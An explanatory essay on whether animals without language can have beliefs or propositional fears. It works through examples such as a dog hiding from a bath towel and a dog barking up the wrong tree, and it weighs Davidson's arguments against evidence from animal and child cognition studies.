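# Beliefs and Fears in Creatures Without Language: Can Learned Association Count as Propositional Thought?

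## What does it mean to say that an animal believes or fears something?

Philosophers of mind and psychologists who study animal learning ask whether an animal without language can believe that something is so, or fear that something will happen. For example, an antelope sees a lion and runs. A dog whose owner has bathed it before sees the towel come out and hides under the bed. Most people would say without hesitation that the antelope is afraid of the lion and that the dog thinks it is about to get a bath, but simpler explanations fit what the two animals did just as well.

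According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), Descartes took animals' lack of language as a good reason to deny them any thought, whereas Darwin held that the human mind differs from that of the higher animals only in degree. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan used the example of a dog called Tony, who lifted the latch of a gate and got out, to show why watching an animal does not settle what it thinks. Tony may have wanted to get out and known that lifting the latch would let him out, as an onlooker might conclude. Or perhaps he lifted the latch merely because it could be lifted, with no idea that the gate would open. Or perhaps he had come to associate the latch with the street, wanted the street, and pushed at the latch without understanding how it worked.

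### Four explanations of the same behaviour

The same exercise works for the antelope and the dog. The first possibility is that the behaviour is an unlearned reaction, one that members of the species show without any relevant experience. The antelope may run because a large shape closing in on it triggers running. Such reactions do exist. *Catch me if you can*, a study of how free-living mice dodge one another, notes that a dark disc looming overhead makes laboratory mice run even if they have never met a hawk or an owl. These reactions are useful because, as Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) point out in *Avoidance learning*, an animal's first encounter with danger in nature could kill it before it could learn from it.

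The dog's reaction to the bath towel may depend less on learning than it seems to, even though nothing in dogs' ancestry prepared them for towels. *Safety out of control* describes an argument by the psychologist Robert Bolles that when an animal acquires an avoidance response very quickly, the response was already one of its innate defences. Hiding is plausibly one of these defences. Unlearned behaviour can also be flexible. Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, studied how instinctive escape depends on what mice have learned about the space around them. So an antelope's choice of a good escape route does not show that it thinks anything about the lion.

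The behaviour could instead be a learned habit, a response that a situation triggers regardless of the present value of its outcome. The dog once dived under the bed when the towel appeared, the bath came later or not at all, and now the sight of the towel triggers the dive. The dog need no longer think about baths. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Solomon's group that makes this explanation more plausible. The group trained dogs to jump a barrier when a buzzer sounded, because a shock followed the buzzer. They then sounded the buzzer repeatedly without the shock, which normally reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had switched off the shock device for good. We would expect a habit to persist in this way, though the result does not prove that the jumping was a habit.

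On a third account, the dog expects an outcome. The towel activates a representation of the bath, and the dog hides because it dislikes baths. Similarly, the antelope has seen lions chase, so seeing a lion activates a representation of the chase. Finally, the dog may believe that a bath is coming. It takes this to be true and can combine it with whatever else it knows and wants.

These accounts agree about the hiding and the running. They part company over what the animals would do next.

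| Explanation | The dog | The antelope |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned reaction | A puppy that has never had a bath also hides from the towel. | A calf that has never met a lion runs from the first one. |
| Learned habit | The dog still hides after baths without a towel have become pleasant. | The antelope still runs from lions after a fence has made running pointless. |
| Expectation of an outcome | The dog stops hiding once baths without a towel have become pleasant. | The antelope runs at whatever has come before a chase, and less at lions that never chase. |
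| Belief that something is so | The dog, having seen its owner throw out the bathtub, stays put when the towel appears. | The antelope runs, freezes or leads its calf away, depending on what else it knows about this lion. |

The predictions are rough. An animal can do one thing for several reasons at once, and variety of response is weak evidence by itself, since large prey mammals have many options besides flight. *Reactive anti-predator behavioral strategy shaped by predator characteristics* lists defence, visual and auditory signalling, and heightened vigilance among them. The distinction between expectation and belief is the least secure in the table. Expecting a bath sounds much like believing that one is coming, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether the two are the same.

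### Propositions, and attitudes towards them

A proposition is what a that-clause expresses, such as that a bath is coming, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition, so a proposition is not a string of words in any particular language. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form for reporting one as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is the proposition. For example, the dog (S) believes (A) that a bath is coming (P). Other dogs might hope or fear that a bath is coming, and the proposition would be the same. The content of a mental state is what the state represents to be so. An intentional ascription credits something with a belief, desire, fear or other state that is about something. "Intentional"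 here does not mean "on purpose".

People, including scientists, routinely attribute beliefs and fears to animals. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* begins with a cat that thinks it is time to be fed. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How animals survive in a savanna full of predators*, the researcher Liana Zanette reports that impala, a kind of antelope, are more afraid of lions than of other predators. Hoofed animals were more likely to run from the sounds of lions and African wild dogs than from the sounds of cheetahs, although warthogs ran from all of them equally.

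Zanette's statement has an object, lions, but no that-clause. Fearing a lion and fearing that the lion will attack are different states, and either can occur without the other. A ranger in a closed truck may fear that the lion will attack a stray calf without being afraid of the lion. A visitor to a zoo may be afraid of the lion behind the glass while being sure that it will not attack. Only the fear with a that-clause has a content that can turn out true or false. Zanette thinks impala fear lions most because a lion that decides to catch one will very probably kill it. That fact about lions could have shaped the reactions of impala over many generations, or of one impala over its life, without any impala ever having represented the probability of its own death. So the fact that an antelope is afraid of lions does not settle whether it has a propositional attitude.

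Believing also differs from detecting. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward toward magnetic north, so following it north takes the bacteria down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske was willing to say that the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-poor water, because indicating that direction is their function. But he did not think the bacteria had beliefs, which on his view require an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly through associative learning and ready to guide what the organism does. He regarded how rich the set has to be as a matter of terminology.

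In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen distinguish believing something from merely registering a stimulus by how well each predicts behavior. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid, so anyone who knows that an ant has registered the smell knows more or less what it will do. But knowing that Harry believes the sun is shining isn't enough to predict what he will do, since he may go to the beach for a tan or stay at home for fear of skin cancer. A belief produces action only together with other beliefs and desires.

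On this account, learning alone is not enough to take an animal from detection to belief. The piping plover, a shorebird, feigns a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, and it can learn which people are harmless. It learns when to start the display, but the display stays the same and remains its only reaction once it has classed something as a predator near the nest. The dog under the bed might be like the plover, and experience may have done no more than add the towel to the things that make it hide.

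### Association

On almost anyone's account, the dog has undergone associative learning. An association is a link by which activating one representation activates another representation or a response. For most people, the thought of salt brings up the thought of pepper without any reasoning in between. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* compares an association to a footpath that becomes easier to take with each use.

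Psychologists distinguish two ways of producing such links. Pavlovian conditioning is learning that follows from a relation between a cue and an outcome, whatever the animal does. A dog drools at the rattle of the biscuit tin because biscuits have followed the rattle, and they would have followed whether it drooled or not. Instrumental conditioning is learning that follows from a relation between the animal's own action and an outcome: a dog scratches at the back door because scratching has got the door opened. The dog and the towel may well involve both. The towel comes before the bath regardless of what the dog does, and hiding may put the bath off. (What exactly the animal stores as the trials go by is a further matter.)

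If the dog has only a link from towel to bath, it is not obvious that it has a belief, because it may not have represented anything as being so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* contrasts association with predication, which is representing a thing as having a property. Someone who associates the ideas of green and toucan will tend to think of one when they think of the other. This association concerns only the order in which ideas arise, whereas the thought "that toucan is green" represents the bird as being a certain way and may be wrong.

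The same entry gives an example of why this does not settle the question. A child's father always makes dinner as soon as he comes home. The child might learn only a link between two thoughts, so that thinking that daddy is home brings dinner to mind. Or the child might learn that if daddy is home, then dinner will come soon, which is a proposition. The same evenings could teach the child either one, so the fact that an animal learned something by association does not show that what it learned was only an association.

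### Whether, what, and how anyone could know

Suppose someone says that a dog believes a bath is coming. One sceptic might object that the dog has no beliefs at all. A second might grant that the dog has a belief but object to the word "bath", because perhaps the dog believes that something wet is about to happen, or that someone will soon grab it by the collar. A third might have no view on either point and ask what could count as evidence. People often treat these objections as one, but answering one may not answer the others.

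Starzak and Newen show why it matters to separate whether an animal has beliefs from what it believes. They discuss the argument that we are justified in crediting animals with beliefs only if we are justified in crediting them with specific beliefs, and that because we are not, we should not credit them with any. Donald Davidson and Stephen Stich are both famous for arguments of this kind, but they drew different conclusions. Davidson concluded that animals have no beliefs. Stich, as Starzak and Newen read him, concluded only that we could never say what an animal believes, which is compatible with its having many beliefs. Starzak and Newen reject both versions. They hold that flexibility across many situations can be good evidence that an animal has beliefs, even if nobody can put those beliefs into words. That seems right as a point of logic, whatever one makes of the evidence, since one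 can have excellent grounds for thinking that two strangers are having a conversation without knowing what either is saying.

What it takes to have a belief depends on what a belief is, and here philosophers divide.

- Interpretationism is the view that a creature has the beliefs and desires that best make rational sense of its behaviour.
- Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and think in a characteristic pattern.
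- Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content that plays the right causal role.

A dog could count as having beliefs on one of these views and not on another, even if everyone agrees about what the dog does. It could also fall in between, since Starzak and Newen think that states can be more or less belief-like. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a conference abstract, makes language-like representation one of its two criteria for belief. It argues that a vast number of species probably have beliefs, but that the lower boundary is fuzzy.

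Researchers usually test whether an animal has beliefs by inference to the best explanation. They list the rival accounts, work out what each predicts, and see which does best, so the strength of the argument depends on how good the list is. Ruhr University Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) describes birds that hide worms and peanuts. The birds prefer worms and look for them first when hungry, but they go to the peanuts once enough time has passed for worms to become inedible. In Tobias Starzak's view, the best explanation for the switch is that the birds have beliefs about the worms being spoiled and about where the other food is.

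The fact that it sounds natural to say an animal believes or fears something is very weak evidence that it does. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers could not help describing the shapes' interactions as a story about motives. But Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argue that denying an animal a capacity it has is as much a mistake as granting it one it lacks.

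### Belief and consciousness

The discussion so far has not addressed whether the dog has conscious experience. Believing something does not require having it consciously in mind. At any moment, everyone believes a vast number of things, such as that they have a head, but can consciously think about only a few of them. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France. The human case shows that a belief is different from a conscious thought, but it does not alone show that a creature with no conscious experience could have beliefs. Some philosophers tie belief to feeling, and on one recent proposal, belief is a disposition to feel conviction.

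The work of the philosopher Peter Carruthers shows how separate the two questions can be. In 2009 he defended the claim that some invertebrates have concepts. Ten years later he argued that it makes no sense to keep asking whether animals are conscious, because in his view consciousness consists of processing in a human "global workspace" that has no equivalent in other animals. One may reject either claim, but the two are consistent. Conversely, an animal might feel pain or panic without having any beliefs, so the antelope could be terrified without fearing that anything is the case.

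### Why the answer matters

How we explain an animal's behavior matters in practice as well as in theory. Suppose an owner wants a dog to come out from under the bed. If hiding is a habit, the owner should retrain the response. If the dog expects a bath and hates baths, making baths pleasant ought to work better. If it believes that a bath is coming, convincing it otherwise might be enough.

Whether an animal has beliefs is only loosely connected to its moral standing. Philosophers widely regard sentience, roughly the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, as sufficient for moral consideration, so a dog that feels distress counts whether or not it has beliefs. Some add that sophisticated agency can also ground moral status, and beliefs would matter more directly there. Beliefs also matter for how to treat an animal that already counts, because its interests depend on its psychology. If a dog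 can dread a bath when it sees the towel, the harm begins before the bath, and an owner who fetches the towel only to dry the dishes can frighten the dog needlessly.

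## Does having beliefs require language?

Donald Davidson held that belief itself depends on language, which is a stronger claim than that it is difficult to say what an animal believes. He discussed an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm in which a dog barks at the wrong tree. The dog is chasing a squirrel in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and a cat in *Rational Animals* (1982). In the later version, the cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm held that an onlooker who said that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak would almost surely be right.

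Davidson's main argument against this has three premises.

1. Beliefs come in networks. A creature that has one belief has many, and every other propositional attitude, such as hoping or fearing that something is so, needs a stock of beliefs behind it.
2. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief. That includes the idea of objective truth: how things are does not depend on how anyone takes them to be.
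3. Only a creature with a language has that concept.

If all this is true, a creature without language has no beliefs and no fears that something will happen. Davidson held that a thinker must be able to express many thoughts and, above all, to interpret the speech and thoughts of others. So Malcolm would have needed good evidence that his dog had a language before he could credit it with a thought about a cat. Davidson did not mean that every thought needs a sentence to express it, or that people cannot think what they cannot say. He put the word "argument" in inverted commas and admitted that his reasoning could be challenged at several points.

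### Do beliefs come in networks?

Davidson argued that the dog can believe that the cat went up the oak only if it has many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. Without such beliefs, nothing would make its belief a belief about a tree. It also needs particular beliefs, for instance that the cat it saw a moment ago is still in the neighbourhood. Its beliefs must mostly cohere, because a thought's logical relations to other thoughts help make it the thought it is. Davidson had no fixed list of required beliefs in mind, but he thought that wherever we start, we soon reach beliefs that we have no idea how to look for in a dog, and that without them it seems doubtful that the dog has the original belief.

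Much of this is hard to deny. If the dog only ever responded to trees by barking at oaks, it would be odd to say that it had beliefs about them. But animals can have networks too. Baboons recognise one another as individuals and respond to kinship, rank and friendship. When two baboons swap ranks, the others adjust quickly, even if the swap changes the standing of several more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth calculate that a baboon without some way of grouping its companions would have to learn thousands of relations between pairs and tens of thousands among groups of three. When a baboon learns of a fight, whether or not this counts as a belief, many of its other expectations change.

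It also matters which beliefs the network has to contain. Children learn at school that trees need soil and water. A toddler who says that the cat is up the tree may know only that trees are tall, that they have branches and that she can't climb them, yet nobody concludes that she has no belief about the tree. A dog that has chased cats for years may well have learned as much. Davidson himself thought the point about networks suggested only that there "probably can't be much thought without language", which allows that there could be some.

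### Surprise and the concept of belief

The claim that believers need the concept of belief is much stronger. *Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes by Murphy, gives an example that might motivate it. The hammer orchid has a lip that resembles a female wasp, and male wasps try to mate with it. The wasp just mates, and there is no fact about whether it mistook the flower for a female. If a man did the same with a plant that looked like a woman, he might have believed it was a woman, or known better, or been too drunk to care. Murphy explains that, on Davidson's view, we should not credit a creature with beliefs if we can make no sense of its recognising that one of its beliefs was mistaken.

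Davidson used surprise to argue that anyone who has beliefs must have the concept of belief. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A loud noise might startle him whatever he believed, but to be surprised that the coin is missing, he must notice a contrast between what he used to believe and what he believes now. Davidson considered this a belief about a belief, because the man comes to think that his earlier belief was false. Davidson also held that having any single belief requires having many others, and that nobody could have so many beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind. He claimed only that a thinker must be able to reflect on their thoughts, not that they do so whenever they think.

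But when the man finds his pocket empty, he may only register that things are not as he expected and look elsewhere, or he may also think "I was wrong". A believer plausibly must be able to register this mismatch, since we would hardly call a state a belief if no evidence could dislodge it. But he can do that without thinking about his own thoughts. Thinking "I was wrong" does require a thought about his own thoughts, but it is not clear why every believer must be capable of it. Someone can find out the truth and change her mind without considering that her earlier belief was false. Davidson's argument depends on a single kind of surprise that every believer is capable of and that also involves a belief about a belief, and he has not shown that there is one.

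A 1928 study of monkeys by the psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh helps show the difference. Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him put a piece of banana under one of two cups, then secretly replaced the banana with lettuce. The monkeys ate lettuce willingly enough when they had seen lettuce go under the cup. But a monkey that had seen banana go under it would reach out, stop, leave the lettuce, and search around and under the cup. Sometimes it shrieked at the people in the room.

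The monkey was more than startled, since something had led it to look for a particular food in a particular place. But it may not have been surprised in Davidson's sense. Its search makes sense if it still took the banana to be somewhere nearby. It had also been right about what it saw, because there really had been a banana under the cup. A monkey could behave this way without thinking about its own beliefs. So Tinklepaugh's monkeys are good evidence that an animal without language can register that a specific expectation has failed, but weak evidence that it can think of itself as having been mistaken.

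The philosopher Donald Weiss tried to imagine behaviour that would be better evidence of belief without language. Arthur, a superdog from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and has no language and no contact with other creatures. One day he heats a shiny piece of metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He tries again, more slowly, and fails. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Davidson complained that Weiss's description begged the question, but he accepted that if Arthur is surprised, Arthur has beliefs and reflects on them. Yet Arthur has never spoken to anyone, so Davidson's view implies that Arthur is not surprised. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to doubt that surprise depends on language.

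### Children who talk before they understand false belief

Young children also test the claim, because they have language but may lack the concept of belief. In the standard false-belief test, a child watches a character put a sweet in one place and leave. Someone moves the sweet, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it when he comes back. Most three-year-olds point to where the sweet is now. At around four, children begin to say that he will look where he left it. Yet well before this, children talk fluently about what they want and where they think the ball has gone. Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, describes a girl of two and a half who saw a child fall over in the park and explained that the child was crying because she wanted her mommy. It would be strange to deny that the girl believed her own explanation.

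Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), uses evidence of this kind to argue that Davidson's argument depends on using "the concept of belief" in two different senses. In a strong sense, having the concept means understanding that people act on representations of the world that may be false, which is what the false-belief test measures. In a weak sense, it means only appreciating that things may not be as one takes them to be. The strong concept plausibly depends on language, but toddlers who can talk seem to have beliefs without having that concept. It is more plausible that every believer has the weak concept, but doubtful that only speakers do. Davidson can make each premise look true by choosing a different sense for each, but then the premises don't together show that belief requires language.

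Psychologists have reported that infants too young to talk also keep track of an actor's false belief. Andrews doubts that these studies show an understanding of belief, because the infants might form the right expectation in some other way. She thinks even four-year-olds have nothing like a robust understanding of it. Neither outcome gives Davidson much support. If the infants do understand false belief, they do so without speech, and if Andrews is right, many fluent speakers believe things without a full concept of belief.

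There is similar evidence about great apes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* describes a problem with early work on whether chimpanzees understand minds. Researchers had to train the chimpanzees to use signals in place of a child's verbal answers, so association might explain the answers. Tracking where an ape looks avoids this problem. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a man in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while another man watched. After the watcher went away, the man in the costume left. When the watcher came back, the apes tended to look towards the haystack where he would wrongly expect to find the man in the costume.

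An ape might predict where a person will search by using a simple rule, for example that people look for things where they last saw them. In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried to rule out some explanations of this kind. They let apes handle a barrier that looked solid from a distance but, for some of the apes, was see-through up close. All the apes then watched a film in which an actor was behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that knew the barrier as solid anticipated that the actor would search in the wrong place. They must have drawn on their own experience of what can be seen through the barrier. However, apes had failed earlier tests in which they had to choose a container, and several attempts to repeat this type of looking test with human infants and children have failed.

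We can confidently conclude only that some apes sometimes anticipate what a mistaken person will do. That falls short of understanding that the person is mistaken. *Awareness of Belief* explains how an ape could do the first without the second. If the purpose of being aware of others' beliefs is to coordinate with them, it matters that one person's beliefs differ from another's, but not whose are false. An ape might be good at keeping track of such differences without having any concept of truth.

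Roskies's weak concept seems easier to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys saw two eggplants go behind a screen one after the other. When the screen went up, they looked longer if there was only one eggplant than if there were two. Five-month-old human infants do much the same with toys. Roskies counts such results against Davidson, but like the behaviour of Tinklepaugh's monkeys, they are evidence only that the subjects detect a mismatch. A thermostat also reacts to a difference in temperature, and nobody thinks it has a concept of reality. If looking longer is enough for the weak concept, animals without language have it. Otherwise, we need to know what else the concept requires and whether toddlers meet that requirement.

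### Does the idea of truth require a second person?

Davidson thought that only speakers have the concept of belief, and he argued for this using what he called triangulation. A person bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance. If he could move, he could work out the distance by sighting the object from a second position. Davidson suggested that our sense of an objective world also depends on a second position, that of another creature responding to the same object. Language forms the baseline between the two creatures. When they disagree, they can recognize a difference between how one of them takes the object to be and how it is.

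*Donald Davidson* gives the example of two monkeys that scream at lions. Each comes to respond to the other's scream as it would to a lion, by climbing a tree. One day, in bad light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey, which has recognised the lion, sees this wrong response, and the two might develop a way of reacting to such responses. A monkey on its own might also fail to climb the tree and have an unpleasant experience, but on Davidson's view it could not think that it had made a mistake.

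Davidson also used triangulation to explain what determines the object of a thought. When the towel appears, the causes of the dog's reaction include the towel, the light it reflects and the pattern that the light makes on the dog's retina. In a passage that Couto (2022) quotes in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, Davidson argues that a reaction is a response to the towel rather than to the light because a teacher and a learner both react to the same part of the causal chain. Without someone who shares the reaction, he saw no grounds for picking one cause over another.

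Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that triangulation does not answer that question, and that Davidson's reasons show, at best, that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must already have done so. Arthur, a superdog who has never met anyone, would then still count as a possible thinker, because he might have been able to triangulate with another superdog.

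The argument has two other gaps that are just as serious. First, it doesn't explain why the baseline has to be language, when two animals can follow each other's gaze or respond to each other's alarm calls. The two monkeys in the example only scream. Second, a creature that triangulates must already treat its partner as separate from itself. That takes some idea of an independent world, which is what Davidson wanted triangulation to explain. Davidson admitted he could not show that communication is the only way to arrive at the idea of truth, though he could not see another.

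### Did Davidson deny that animals think?

Couto argues that Davidson did not mean to deny that animals without language can think. On Couto's reading, Davidson showed only that nobody could ever confirm that they do. Saying that Fido believes his owner is home may help us predict what Fido will do, but that does not make it literally true. Davidson's own example was a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knows nothing about missiles might have no better way to predict its path than to suppose that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. That person would have a good reason to say so but would still be wrong. Davidson granted that many animals are far more like us than missiles are in the range of things they do, and that we often have no better way to explain their behaviour than to attribute thoughts to them.

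Couto's reading has support in the texts. In 1975 Davidson called his view a proposal that we need not accept, and later, discussing a monkey's alarm cry, he said he was not arguing that monkeys have no beliefs. But *Rational Animals* states without qualification that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language." Couto also quotes Davidson's remark that his considerations "do not amount to a demonstration", but that remark comes before the argument about the concept of belief and refers to what he had said up to then. Couto's reading therefore describes what Davidson showed more accurately than what he believed.

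Scepticism about animal minds is also an awkward position for an interpretationist. As Roskies explains, interpretationists hold that a creature has exactly the beliefs that the best interpretation attributes to it. A sceptic has to deny this, because he says that an animal may have beliefs that no interpretation could establish.

Couto discusses a related difficulty. Davidson thought that interpretation always leaves some alternatives open, even when the subject can speak. For example, a woman pulling on both ends of a piece of string may want to break it, or she may be struggling against herself to find out which side will win. If such uncertainty is a reason to doubt that dogs think, it seems to be a reason to doubt that people do. Couto replies that we have to mention speakers' reasons to explain what they do, whereas an account of stimuli and responses might be enough for other creatures,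 but allows that some readers will find this unconvincing.

Davidson still has a good defence that does not depend on scepticism. A creature may change after a mistake without recognising the mistake. Davidson compared toilet-training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow, since neither the dog nor the bathtub acquires a concept. Young vervet monkeys often give an alarm call for the wrong animal, and adults seem to correct them. This could mean that the young monkeys learn that they were wrong, or merely that their tendency to call changes. A two-year-old who says "no, not doggy, cow" has done something different, because she has rejected one classification in favour of another. On this defence, toddlers have the concept that matters because they already say yes and no to things, so the false-belief test demands too much.

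Davidson's defenders made a similar reply when Kristin Andrews argued that some autistic people speak competently even though they lack the skills needed to interpret other people. They said that these speakers understand more about minds than critics had supposed, and that a few exceptions would not refute a claim about how the concepts of thought and language are related.

This defence gives Davidson a possible reply about toddlers, but it does not explain why only speech could count as rejecting a classification. An animal that goes back, checks and undoes what it did at least does more than a repaired bathtub. If it also gets better at avoiding the same error, it seems to be up to Davidson to explain what is missing.

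### What exactly does the dog believe?

Davidson had a separate objection to Malcolm's dog example that does not depend on the concept of belief. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat climbed the oldest tree in sight, or that the cat returned to the tree it climbed last time? Davidson found such questions hard to make sense of and concluded that we cannot distinguish between quite different things the dog might believe.

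Swapping one description of a thing for another can make a true report of belief false, even where it would leave an ordinary statement true. If the cat went up the oak, and the oak is the oldest tree in sight, then the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. But suppose a neighbour saw the cat go up the oak and wrongly thinks that the maple is older. She believes that the cat is in the oak, but not that it is in the oldest tree in sight. If someone asks her to put a ladder against the oldest tree, she will put it against the maple. Philosophers call this feature of belief reports semantic opacity, and Davidson treated it as a mark of propositional attitudes. It reflects how people's actions depend on the way they think of things. We can ask the neighbour which tree she takes to be the oldest, but it is not clear that there is any fact about which tree the dog takes to be the oldest.

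Stephen Stich made a similar argument about Fido, a dog said to believe that there is a meaty bone in the backyard. He argued that having the concept of a backyard requires some grasp of houses, fences and property lines, which is more than we can expect of Fido. On whether animals have beliefs, Couto quotes the answer that Stich borrowed from his young son: a little bit they do, and a little bit they don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich accepted that animals have beliefs if ascribing them is only a tool for prediction, but not if an ascription has to describe accurately what the animal believes.

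According to *Donald Davidson*, Ludwig Wittgenstein said that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but that we cannot say it expects its master to beat it tomorrow. A dog that cowers gives us some reason to think it expects something bad soon. It is much harder to imagine what it could do today to show that it expects the beating tomorrow rather than the day after. Creatures without language can be sensitive to elapsed time, as the birds are when they give up on worms they hid too long ago. But "tomorrow" is part of a system of days, which people learn together with the words for them.

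#### Reporting the belief by its object

One way to answer Davidson is to say which tree the dog's belief is about and leave open how the dog thinks of it. We can say of that oak that the dog thinks the cat went up it. Philosophers call this a *de re* report, whereas a *de dicto* report captures the believer's own way of thinking. David Armstrong proposed that we report animal beliefs *de re*. We can then call the oak the oldest tree in sight without implying that the dog thinks of it that way.

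Davidson replied that the dog must still pick out the tree in some way, and asked what description would suit a dog. But a dog can pick out a tree by how it looks and smells, without describing it. Couto accepts that this is a strong argument. Fido can tell his owner from other people without having the concept of an owner or knowing that his owner is also the President of the United States. One can answer for Davidson that snails also discriminate between things, and that doing so is not the same as having a reason to treat them differently.

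A dog might meet a version of the substitution test. Suppose it greets its owner at the door every evening, until one evening she comes in wearing a motorcycle helmet and it backs away barking. Although the figure in the helmet is its owner, it would be false to say the dog thinks its owner has come home, and roughly true to say it thinks a stranger has. When she speaks, it calms down. The dog treats one person in two ways, depending on how she appears to it, which is much what opacity amounts to in the neighbour's case. This does not show that the dog distinguishes between the oak and the oldest tree in sight. As far as we know, nothing a dog does depends on that distinction, so we have no reason to expect its beliefs to reflect it.

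#### Coarser beliefs and simpler concepts

The dog's belief could therefore have a coarser content than any English sentence we use to report it. "The cat went up that tree" may be a rough translation of a belief that has no exact translation. The fact that sentences and many human beliefs draw very fine distinctions doesn't show that every belief does, or that only sentences could give a belief a definite content. Some philosophers think that animals represent the world in pictures or maps instead. Hans-Johann Glock goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and holds that animals have perceptual beliefs that we should not understand as propositional attitudes. On his view, Davidson could be right that propositional attitudes require language even if Malcolm is right that the dog has a belief about the cat.

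Glock also argues that animals can have concepts without language, which would answer Stich if the concepts were of the right kind. Richard Herrnstein's group trained pigeons to peck at photographs that contained a target such as a tree and to ignore the others. The pigeons then sorted photographs they had never seen. This does not establish that they had the concept of a tree. Colin Allen and Marc Hauser point out that we could teach someone to sort distributors from other engine parts by their shape, who would still not have the concept of a distributor.

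Allen proposes a more demanding test, under which it is reasonable to credit an animal with the concept of a tree if it systematically tells some trees from some other things, can detect some of its own errors, and can learn to do better as a result. This is a sensible compromise because it rules out a pigeon that only pecks at the right pictures, but doesn't require an animal to know about soil and water. It also returns us to the question that Davidson's argument left open, because a follower of Davidson will ask whether the animal detects an error or only changes its behavior. If a pigeon turned back to a picture it had wrongly passed over, without any reward or signal, that would be some reason to think it had detected an error.

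#### Indeterminate human beliefs

Human beliefs are often inexact too. Many people who believe there is an elm in the park could not tell an elm from a beech. A three-year-old who says that her father is a doctor may think only that he wears a white coat and makes people better. Perhaps there is no precise proposition that she believes, and "my daddy is a doctor" is just the best available report of what she thinks. If inexact content ruled out belief in the dog, it would rule it out in her as well. Her ability to answer questions makes it easier to find out what she thinks, but speech may be the best evidence of a belief without being necessary for having one.

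We may never be able to say whether the dog hiding under the bed expects a bath, a soaking, or an unpleasant time in the tub. But we can find out whether it also hides from the garden hose, or from the towel after a swim, and each result would rule out some descriptions of what it expects. The remaining content of its expectation would be vague in places, as a small child's idea of a bath presumably is, but it could still be definite enough for the dog to be wrong about what was going to happen.

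## When does behaviour justify ascribing a belief?

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so anyone who says that a dog thinks a bath is coming has inferred it from what the dog does. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, compares this to inferring from the lights going out that a fuse has blown. We accept that the fuse has blown because it is the best explanation we can think of, and Bennett thinks we should accept beliefs in animals on the same grounds. He rejects the idea that "believes there is a predator in the undergrowth" is just a label for behaving in a certain way, as "rodent" is a label for animals with certain features. If it were, attributing the belief to an animal would describe its behaviour without explaining it.

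Explanations of this kind are easy to invent, however. The dog may have hidden because it dislikes baths and believes one is coming. Or it may have wanted a toy it believed was under the bed, or it may love baths and believe that its owner only bathes dogs she has to look for. An animal's behaviour shows what it believes only if we know what it wants, and vice versa. For any single action, we can choose any belief and find a desire that fits it.

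Bennett's solution is to consider the animal's behaviour on many occasions, along with what it perceives. He assumes that an animal's basic desires change slowly, or for reasons we can observe, such as having just eaten. He also expects its beliefs to depend in some regular way on what it can see, hear and smell. A dog that loved baths today would probably love them next week, and it would not struggle when its owner lifted it into the tub. We can therefore test our explanation of what an animal did on one occasion against what it does on the next.

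Even an explanation that passes such tests may credit the animal with too much. Bennett imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical in the water. It usually gets food this way, but we can say exactly when it does this, and what it does, without mentioning food. Now imagine an animal that acts in all sorts of circumstances that have nothing in common except that, in each of them, it can do something that will get it food. Here we need the concept of getting food just to say when the animal acts. Bennett thinks this entitles us to say that it acts because it thinks it will get food. (He allows for mistakes by including circumstances that merely resemble, to the animal's senses, ones in which food is available.)

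By this rule, we have no reason to mention baths if a dog hides only at the sight of the towel. We do have a reason if it also hides when the bath taps run and when its owner picks up the shampoo, but ignores the same towel at the beach. The situations in which it hides share no single sight or sound, but a bath usually follows them. Bennett does not require the dog's response to vary. A warning call that never varies can still be evidence that an animal thinks there is a predator nearby, if many different signs of predators prompt it.

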